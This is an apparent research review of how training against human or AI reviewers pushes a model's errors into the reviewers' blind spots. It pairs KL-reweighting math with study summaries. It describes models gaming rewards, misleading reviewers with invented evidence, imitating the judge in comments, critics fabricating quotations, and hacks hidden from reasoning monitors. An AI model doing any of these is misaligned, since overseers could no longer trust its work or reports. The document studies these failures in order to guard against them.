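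Critics have misled judges in some experiments, but how far this goes in practice is an empirical question. The incentives also depend on how the developer rewards the policy. An assistant rewarded for criticisms the reviewer confirms works against the policy when the reviewer can recognize the flaw, but neither model gains by revealing a flaw the reviewer can't recognize. If the developer rewards both models for approval, they benefit from the same false approvals, even if they never communicate.

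The team can also fail without any adversary. Manheim lists coordination failures, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, and accidental steering, in which one agent changes the system in ways another didn't anticipate. If a person leaves security to a critic trained mostly on other kinds of bugs, the team will miss security holes even though both are looking for errors.

### Is "adversarial" too broad a category?

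*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that it is defined in terms of agents, while most of the others are defined statistically. Mixing the two kinds of definition makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they are complete.

The adversarial category is broad enough to include both deliberate deception and agents that simply find a gap in their incentives. In one of the post's examples, a developer trained an agent to move around a room but set no penalty for leaving the room, which ended the episode. Because rewards were hard to earn and penalties were common, the agent learned to walk straight out. The post discusses this example in a proposed subdivision of the category, alongside executives who knowingly mislead others by inflating earnings reports to get a bonus.

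The post's author partly withdraws both complaints, concluding that Goodhart effects may not fit any single formalism and that the category is worth keeping if subdivided. Manheim's reply to the post gives a better defense. He argues that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. An adversary therefore breaks the link between score and quality in the same ways a single agent does, by selecting for noise, pushing outputs into untested territory or changing the score directly. The term "adversarial" describes why the failure happened.

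The objection is correct that adversarial and causal Goodhart overlap, but the adversarial category is still useful. A clean log that hides a failure is causal Goodhart whether or not the policy anticipated the reviewer's reaction, and showing the team the suppressed errors closes that gap either way. If the policy did anticipate the reaction, the developer also has to expect the policy to look for another gap.

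## What each mode predicts about where errors go

The Goodhart effects differ in why a wrong output earns a high score. Once the scores are given, one formula describes for all of them how training under a KL penalty changes the mix of outputs, including which errors become more or less common.

### How a KL penalty reweights outputs

Let *r*(*y*) be the score of output *y* for some prompt, and let *b* be the weight of the KL penalty (λ in earlier examples). Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

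$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best policy follows the same reweighting rule as in the earlier example with three outputs:

$$\pi_b(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives $r(y) = b \log(\pi_b(y)/\pi_0(y)) + b \log Z$. Substituting this into the quantity to be maximized turns it into

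$$b \log Z - b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b)$$

The term *b* log *Z* is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if π equals $\pi_b$, so no other policy does as well.

An output becomes more common if its score is above *b* log *Z*. Under a heavy penalty, this break-even score is close to the average score of the initial policy's outputs, and it rises toward the highest available score as the penalty gets lighter. An error can therefore become more common even if correct outputs score higher. It only has to exceed the break-even score, and at first the policy's obvious failures make it lower.

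### Visible and hidden errors

Suppose 60% of an initial policy's outputs are correct, 30% contain errors the team can see, and 10% contain errors in the joint blind spot. (The numbers are invented.) The team can't tell blind-spot errors from correct outputs, so it scores both at 0.9. It scores visible errors at 0.2.

With *b* = 0.35, exp(0.9/0.35) is about 13.1 and exp(0.2/0.35) is about 1.8. Multiplying by the initial shares gives 7.85 for correct outputs, 0.53 for visible errors and 1.31 for blind-spot errors. These add up to 9.69, so the new shares are about 81%, 5.5% and 13.5%.

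Errors have fallen by about half, from 40% of outputs to 19%, but the proportion of them that are blind-spot errors has risen from 25% to 71%. A mistake in the trained model's work is now probably one that the review team can't detect.

Further training can't make this much worse. It multiplies the shares of equally scored outputs by the same factor, so there are always six correct outputs for each blind-spot error, and blind-spot errors can never exceed one seventh (14.3%) of outputs. More generally, if the team gives low scores to a share *v* of the initial outputs and the same high score to the rest, the share of an error that the team always approves can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *v*).

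The result is very different if blind-spot errors score a little higher than correct outputs. A program that skips an awkward security check, for example, may score higher because it is shorter and easier to read. The table compares the case where both score 0.9 with the case where correct outputs score 0.85 and blind-spot errors score 0.95.

| Penalty weight *b* | Correct, equal scores | Blind-spot errors, equal scores | Correct, if errors score higher | Blind-spot errors, if they score higher |
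|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.35 | 81% | 13.5% | 77% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.02 | 86% | 14% | 4% | 96% |

If blind-spot errors score higher, accuracy peaks at about 78% when *b* is near 0.25, then collapses as *b* decreases further. This doesn't require extreme optimization, since the KL divergence at *b* = 0.02 is 2.07, about the same as for choosing the best of 20 outputs.

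Outputs compete only with other outputs for the same prompt, so the damage depends on how hard the task is. On a hard task, the initial policy might be correct 10% of the time, make visible errors 60% of the time and make blind-spot errors 30% of the time. With equal scores and *b* = 0.35, correct outputs rise to 21% and blind-spot errors to 62%. On an easy task that starts with 1% blind-spot errors and 4% visible errors, blind-spot errors stay at about 1%. Blind-spot errors are therefore concentrated in tasks where the policy rarely produces a correct answer, even if the team's blind spot is the same on every task.

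### Larger share, higher rate or new errors

The claim that training pushes errors into the blind spot could mean that hidden errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors, that the policy makes hidden errors more often, or that it makes hidden errors it never made before. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that training increases hidden errors' share of all errors. If the blind-spot errors in the first example score 0.7 instead of 0.9, training at *b* = 0.35 reduces them from 10% of outputs to 8%. Their share of all errors still rises from 25% to 58%, because visible errors fall faster. This happens whenever hidden errors score higher than visible ones, which is nearly true by definition. A developer who learns only that most remaining errors are hidden can't conclude that training did any harm.

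The rate can be higher only if hidden errors score above the break-even point. Deceptive inflation is a claim that the rate is higher, because it requires overestimation to rise.

The formula can't produce new errors, because multiplying a probability of zero by anything leaves zero. A language model gives almost every output some probability, so in practice a "new" error is one that was too rare to appear in any test. Real training can also have effects that the formula leaves out. It changes one set of model weights for all prompts, so rewarding an output for one prompt also affects what the model writes for others.

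### Robots that open the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on robots, where a simulator can record exactly which object moved. The study trained policies against Robometer, a reward model that uses eight video frames to estimate the probability that the robot has carried out an instruction. No person or assistant took part in the scoring, but Robometer had a similar blind spot. It recognized the action but often missed which object the robot acted on.

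In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot didn't do this and instead pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Over five training runs against Robometer, success rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9.

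Five other runs used the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. Success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.6, which was not statistically significant. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the difference came from the reward. Training against another reward model, RoboReward-8B, again raised both success (by 5.9 points) and wrong-object failures (by 11.6).

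A developer who made the usual checks would have noticed nothing wrong. Success was rising, and Robometer looked accurate: a randomly chosen success from the initial policy outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. For wrong-object failures, that figure was only 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was still high because 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds. Most of those made little progress, and successes outscored them 91% of the time.

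Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. Because both scores were far above the overall average, training increased both outcomes at the expense of attempts that achieved little. In a related study with a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues repeated the same starting situations before and after training. Of the attempts that had initially failed in some way other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

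The formula predicts the direction of these changes better than their size. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial policy's attempts until their average score rose as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the average increases across eight actual runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For another reward, which combined Robometer with a classifier trained to recognize success, the same method predicted a 27.7-point gain in success, but the actual gain was 15.5 points.

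They also found the more harmful case, in which errors replace correct behavior. In a restricted form of training, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, which determined how the robot moved. The patterns that Robometer scored highest mostly made the robot open the wrong drawer. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

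### Predicting the errors before training

The strongest evidence comes from a stacking task, for which Luo and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same color beside it. The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was.

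When the decoy was in the favored position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted an increase in wrong stacks, which rose from 20% of attempts to 69%. When the correct cube was in the favored position, they predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. They also predicted no increase for an arrangement that mixed near-red and blue decoys, and wrong stacks again fell to zero.

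These results depend on comparing an error's score with the scores of the alternatives the policy is choosing between. With the correct cube in the favored position, wrong stacks still scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts, so a comparison with that average would have predicted growth. But the policy was in effect choosing between positions, so the relevant comparison was with correct stacks, which scored 0.73. A developer has to identify the alternatives before training, because choosing the comparison afterward could make almost any result fit. The researchers applied the rule to nine full training studies, making seven of the predictions before training, and the rule got the direction right in all nine.

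The effect carried over to a physical robot. In 120 trials each, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, compared with 24.2% for policies trained against Robometer and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's record.

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by editing the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the frames again and scored the new frames with Robometer. Pulling the wrong drawer then earned no credit. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, this training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%. A cruder rule,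 which gave no reward if any other object moved more than 1 mm, failed because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successful attempts had nudged another drawer.

For a review team, the closest counterpart is to hide a feature that earns undeserved credit, for example, by removing comments from a program before the critic reads it. That works only for features someone has already identified. The advance check has the same limitation. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a training run, but someone had to label which attempts were wrong-object failures. A person watching a robot can do this easily, but errors in a joint blind spot have to be labeled by someone who can recognize the errors the team misses.

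### Agreeing with a user's mistake

The same mathematics applies to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that if an initial policy shows some behavior with probability *p* on a prompt, training changes that probability by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of exp(score/*b*) over outputs that show the behavior and $m_0$ is the average over those that don't. Applied to blind-spot errors in the first example, *p* is 0.1, $m_1$ is 13.1, $m_0$ is 9.3 and *Z* is 9.7. The change is 3.5 percentage points, which takes these errors from 10% to 13.5%. If the policy always or never shows a behavior on some prompt, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and training leaves the behavior alone.

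Under light optimization, a behavior becomes more common if the outputs that show it have a higher average score than those that don't. Strong optimization can reverse the direction of this change if a few outputs have very high scores.

Shapira and colleagues trace these scores to the raters who compare responses. In their model, a reward model favors agreement exactly when the raters' log odds of preferring an agreeing response to a correcting one are positive on average. Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is unusually convincing. The log odds are 0.41 in each of the nine and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is about −0.09 and the reward model favors correction. An AI assistant could therefore offset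 many mild preferences for agreement by making a few corrections almost impossible to reject.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a language model answer the prompts and kept the best-scoring of *n* responses. As *n* grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less common on the others. This confirms the predicted direction for selection, which leaves the language model unchanged, and the robot experiments test the prediction in training.

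Raters may favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If the assistant also has that misconception, the mistake is in the team's joint blind spot. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions do the most damage when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses.

Their remedy is to subtract the smallest penalty that stops the behavior from growing, which is *b* log($m_1$/$m_0$). In the example, this takes about 0.12 off the score of each blind-spot error. The remedy is feasible, though imperfect, for sycophancy, because a program can compare a response with what the user seems to believe. For a joint blind spot, it would require a way to detect the errors that the team misses.

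### Direction and timing

*SimHack* finds that the initial policy alone doesn't predict when reward hacking sets in, which may seem to contradict the robot results. The paper defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the outputs exploit a loophole. In its main set of programming tasks, the prompt mentions a function that will test the solution but doesn't provide it, so the model can write the function itself and make it accept any solution.

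Some policies that cheated more often before training took longer to reach onset than policies that had cheated less. Even when the researchers used five runs to estimate the typical onset of five others with the same recipe, they were off by 24% on average. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model was off by only 11%. It accounted for the order of the problems, the number of samples per problem and the learning rate, as well as the initial policy's behavior.

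Most of the conflict disappears because the reweighting rule depends on the scores as well as the rate at which a policy cheats. Suppose one kind of error starts at 10% of outputs and scores 0.1 higher than correct outputs, while another starts at 1% and scores 0.3 higher. If each competes separately with correct outputs that start at 60%, the common error catches up with them at *b* = 0.056 and the rare one at *b* = 0.073. The rare error therefore needs less optimization to catch up, even though it starts out a tenth as common.

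Luo and colleagues predict which errors will grow, while *SimHack* predicts how many steps it will take until cheating dominates. A higher learning rate can make this happen sooner without changing which outputs have the advantage.

In the programming tasks, successful cheating and a correct solution earn the same reward, so the formula keeps their ratio fixed on each problem. Cheating could then end up more common than correct solutions only where it started out more common. The simulator also allows cheating to spread from one problem to others, which seems plausible because a test function that accepts anything works on every problem, while a correct solution usually works on only one. In a second set of tasks, programs that were simply wrong but passed the visible examples were relatively common at first. Answers written specifically to match those examples were much rarer, but they came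 to dominate. A check based on the initial policy could underestimate an error that spreads this easily.

Egashira and colleagues found a departure from the formula in the opposite direction. The formula predicts that any phrase their arithmetic checker rewarded should spread. For each phrase, they measured the conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the initial policy's answers containing it really were. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, but rare ones faded even though the checker rewarded them every time. They faded because the model was also learning to do the arithmetic correctly and moved away from the behavior that went with those phrases.

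The initial rate of false approvals is also a poor guide to how well training will go. In another of their experiments, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. When it accepted them on only one side of the right answer, it approved fewer wrong answers at the start but training went worse, probably because the errors pushed the model steadily in one direction.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a method that uses both how often an AI judge accepts an exploit and how often the starting policy produces it. To vary how often the policy produced each exploit, the researchers planted different exploits in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples they used to prepare it. They measured the judge's response to specific strings instead of averaging over similar ones, because a single string's acceptance rate could differ from its group's average by up to 67 percentage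 points. Similarly, a review team that catches most errors of some kind could still always approve one variant, and that variant is the one likely to become more common.

Chance and how easily a bias can be discovered still affect when policies exploit it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases planted in an AI judge, and they never exploited the other two.

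### What the modes predict for a review team

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Under this formula, continued training keeps amplifying the bias but not the noise. The table applies this distinction and the definitions of the effects to a review team. Its predictions are inferences, not published results.

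| Reason errors score well | Where errors remain | When they appear | Direction with more training | Adding similar reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Scattered, with more where verdicts vary most | Throughout training, with no clear onset | Errors become rarer, but more slowly than with perfect verdicts | Helps, because luck averages out |
| Extreme outputs | In outputs unlike those in the original tests | After the policy leaves the tested range | Errors become rarer at first, then more common | Helps little if all of them find the new outputs hard |
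| Partial observation | Where right and wrong outputs look the same to the team, including in ordinary work | From the start, since the blind spot is older than the training | Hidden errors make up a growing share, and total errors may fall or rise | Doesn't help unless someone sees or checks something different |
| Adversary | Wherever the policy expects the current team not to look | Possibly suddenly, once the policy can anticipate its reviewers | Hidden errors can rise from almost nothing | Helps until the policy adapts |

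In the noise case, the team from the earlier example approves 90% of correct outputs and a random 25% of flawed ones, so every flawed output has an average score of 0.25. With *b* = 0.35, flawed outputs fall from 40% of the total to about 9%. Every kind of flaw shrinks by the same factor, so errors don't build up in a blind spot.

The last column of the table depends on how much the reviewers' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found 51 items in a 1,000-item test that all nine AI judges got wrong. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each right 91% to 93% of the time. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have with independent errors.

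Adding five weaker models to a panel of six stronger ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, from about 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies on their own. A new reviewer is most useful if they catch errors that the others miss, so they need to be competent as well as different from the others.

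In the example with equal scores, suppose a new reviewer can recognize four of every ten blind-spot errors. The initial policy then has a visible error rate of 34% and a hidden error rate of 6%, and training at *b* = 0.35 raises the hidden rate to 8.5% instead of 13.5%.

A developer can also compare the error rate among approved outputs before and after training. In the example with random approval, that rate falls from 16% to 3%. If the errors are in a joint blind spot and score the same as correct outputs, the rate stays at 14%. It rises if hidden errors score higher than correct outputs, if training moves the policy into untested territory, or if the policy learns to anticipate its reviewers. Auditors who can recognize the errors would usually need about 100 approved outputs to tell 3% from 14%.

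## Experiments that trained models against human or AI judges

In the robot experiments, a simulator recorded every error, but human reviewers are needed to find out which of a language model's errors people approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks with known answers, using rewards that imitated human verdicts. They compared how often people approved the models' wrong outputs before and after training.

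### More approval without better answers

One task was reading comprehension, in which the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The other was programming, where a solution counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests for the problem, 34 on average. Both initial policies had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

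Wen and colleagues trained two reward models for the reading task, one on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. They had too few human verdicts to do the same for programming, so they first watched how people check programs. Reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

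Thirty-five freelancers reviewed the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students reviewed the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on tests of their own. No reviewer had an AI assistant or knew which model had produced an output.

| Result | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
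| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three runs. If we assume that it didn't change at all, approval rose by the increase in false approvals minus the increase in false rejections, and reviewers' errors rose by the sum of the two increases. This implies that in programming, false approvals rose by about 14% of all outputs, while false rejections stayed the same. With the Chatbot Arena reward, false approvals rose by about 8% of outputs and false rejections fell by 1%. With the task-specific reward, both rose, by about 11% and 5%. All three trained policies meet the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the initial policy, since reviewers overestimated them more and approved them more often.

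The programming result is better evidence about competent reviewers, because the reviewers in the reading task were weak from the start. Their error rate was already above 40%, when guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Wen and colleagues counted a reviewer who was exactly 50% confident as rejecting the answer, which adds an error whenever the answer is right, so the later error rate of 58.5% may not mean the reviewers did worse than guessing.

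The last row of the table covers only questions that both the initial and the trained policy got wrong, so the increase can't come from the trained policy failing on different questions. Its wrong answers were more convincing than the initial policy's wrong answers to the same questions. But this comparison doesn't test the prediction that hidden errors are concentrated in tasks where the policy rarely produces a right answer.

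Accuracy hardly rose, so hidden errors must have largely replaced visible ones. If training had only removed visible errors, a larger share of the remaining errors would also be hidden, but accuracy should have risen. Under the reweighting formula, hidden errors can replace visible ones if the policy seldom produces a right answer to the question, or if convincing wrong answers score higher than right ones.

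Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. These policies became more accurate, and their errors misled reviewers far less often. So whether reinforcement learning makes errors this convincing depends on the reward. Reviewer carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of reviewers, depending on the run. The programming result comes from ten reviewers and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

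### Programs that pass the tests reviewers write

In the reading task, the initial policy often argued inconsistently for a wrong answer, sometimes starting with one choice and ending with the other. The trained policy argued for the same answer throughout, picking out fragments of the passage that supported it or inventing evidence, including plausible statistics.

The trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas the initial policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial policy's program. The trained policy's program was still harder to recognize as wrong, because it passed every test the reviewers tried. Its tangled code was also hard to read, so they had to rely on those tests.

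This is close to the partial-observation pattern. A reviewer who runs a few simple tests sees how the program behaves on those inputs and has to guess the rest. Training rewarded success on simple inputs, and the remaining errors affected inputs that reviewers didn't try. Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict the reviewers' tests. But the same errors could have arisen without the policy modeling the reviewers, since the training tests and the reviewers' tests were both simple.

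The errors were also hard to detect from the model's internal activations. One detector that uses such activations had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than chance on the policies in this study.

An AI assistant might have caught many of these errors by generating harder tests. Unassisted people missed them, but the study can't show how many an assistant would also have missed.

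### A judge weaker than the policy

Developers also train models on the verdicts of AI judges, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the judge may be weaker than the model it is judging. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

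The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of favorable votes. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

In a second setup, called debate, the policy also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If the solver received a fraction *r* of the votes, the critic received a reward of 1 − *r*. The judge stayed fixed while the solver and critic learned.

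| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with an opposing critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the truth. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more in practice than the 45% recovery, because a developer without true answers doesn't have to guess when to stop training.

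Some of this stability may come from slower training. For debate, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch, so the solver had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge. Slower training alone wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak, but the difference in peaks is only two points, based on three runs with the judge alone and four with debate. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

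The policy trained on the judge alone learned tactics that had little to do with mathematics, such as declaring problems flawed, using authoritative language and inserting comments that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by the 60% point. Over the same run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

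Causal Goodhart fits this result, since a comment that imitates the judge can win votes without changing the answer. Extremal Goodhart also contributes if the judge was reliable on ordinary solutions but failed on ones full of such comments. Kenton and colleagues could have separated the two by adding the comments to the initial policy's solutions and checking whether the judge's votes changed. Luck in the votes doesn't explain the result, because the reward averaged eight votes and the same tactics worked repeatedly.

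The tactics also transferred easily to new problems. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, the reward from true answers rose quickly on the training problems but carried over to new ones less well than the reward from the judge. They suggest that the judge may have the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. This supports *SimHack*'s assumption that cheating can spread from one task to others.

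Two simpler remedies made matters worse. Asking for short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it scored them one at a time, because factors other than correctness influenced the choice. RLHF may have the same problem, since it usually relies on comparisons.

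In another test, Kenton and colleagues prompted the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training brought its accuracy back to about its usual peak, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win votes. This is some evidence that the reward can override an aim given in a prompt. The researchers call the test mild, and it doesn't show whether the reward would also override the same aim if it came from earlier training.

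### Critics that win with bad arguments

The critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer until the judge, which favored long arguments, rejected almost every solution. The judge's verdicts then contained little information about which solutions were right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words.

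Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a critic held to that limit might notice an error and still be unable to show the judge why it matters. Training would then favor the error just as if the critic had missed it.

Instructions didn't make the critic honest. The default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it almost stopped doing so during training. It learned to point out skipped steps, which was often fair, and to complain that the problem was ambiguously worded, which seldom won a majority of votes.

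The critic behaved much worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. It regularly invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought the accuracy of training under the weakened judge nearly up to that of ordinary debate under the normal judge, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

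Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a Qwen model on an easier set of mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy also rose in that experiment, but critics increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. The Qwen model could already solve and check most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The task can't be the whole explanation, because critics also exploited the judge in Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary runs, on problems the model still had to learn to solve. The word limit and the strength of the judge probably matter at least as much.

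Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic makes a judge's verdicts more accurate. They didn't train a policy, but tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair wrote and criticized answers, and the weaker one judged them. For comparison, the stronger model defended its answer without a critic.

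In three pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked answers much less often once it could read the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues describe such a judge as treating the critic's statement as testimony to summarize instead of a claim to verify.

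They propose checking before training whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. They regard this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs, and in those pairs the two conditions always held or failed together. A human version of the check would be inexpensive, but Liu and colleagues' results showed that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicts how well the judge will do in training.

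A critic must both find errors and convince the judge of them. In another experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned from the true answers while the solver stayed fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. A team whose judge is hard to persuade will therefore approve more errors than one would expect from the joint miss rate.

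Kenton and colleagues also report that in preliminary experiments, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. They conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. A human review team with a fixed assistant may have the same weakness, because the policy can keep learning which errors the assistant misses.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

A reviewer who can read a model's written reasoning may catch shortcuts that aren't visible in the final answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines what happens when training puts direct pressure on that reasoning. In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the report gives the example of a small training run that was not part of any production model.

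Terms associated with reward hacking appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with it became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the initial model produced 100 hacks and the number rose by the same 26%, about 11 of the first 100 would be silent and 89 open, compared with about 46 silent and 80 open among the later 126. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones fell by a tenth. This is a rough estimate, since a suspicious feature isn't always a hack, but a developer who tracked only the suspicious terms would have thought the problem was shrinking.

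In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less. The figures don't establish that the pressure also increased the hacking. As with the installation agent that suppressed its error messages, training removed the sign of a fault more effectively than the fault itself.

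Google avoids using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal, according to a passage of the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. A review team could follow the same rule by having one assistant read the model's reasoning and using its comments only for audits. If those comments influenced the verdicts used in training, they would put the same pressure on the model's reasoning as training on a monitor's output.

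Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that in February, Anthropic noticed its Mythos Preview model writing comments addressed to a "reviewer" on tasks that weren't supposed to have one. The model had also learned to add too many caveats, because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave higher scores to answers with more of them. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training tasks.

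In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. Some human reviewers had dismissed warnings about real faults as false alarms. They were checking training tasks rather than a model's outputs, but a person on a review team can dismiss a correct warning in the same way.

### An experiment on assisted verdicts

The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study had no assistant, and the judge that read critiques in Kenton and colleagues' study was an AI model. Neither experiment trained a policy on the verdicts of people working with an AI assistant. Doing so would be the most direct test of whether training shifts a policy's errors toward those that both the reviewer and the assistant miss, but McAleese and colleagues ruled out such a comparison as too expensive.

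The experiment could begin by sorting the initial policy's errors. Experts with plenty of time and access to every file would find the errors in a sample of programs. Other people would review the same programs without an assistant, and a critic would review them separately. The researchers would then sort the errors by whether both reviewers, only the person, only the critic, or neither caught them. Several people and several runs of the critic would have to examine each program, since a single miss may be bad luck. The researchers should also record how often people dismiss the critic's correct warnings.

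They would then train separate copies of the initial policy on verdicts from people alone, from people with the critic, and from the experts. All the runs should use the same number of comparisons and the same KL penalty. Without the expert-trained copies, it would be hard to tell the effects of faulty verdicts from those of training itself.

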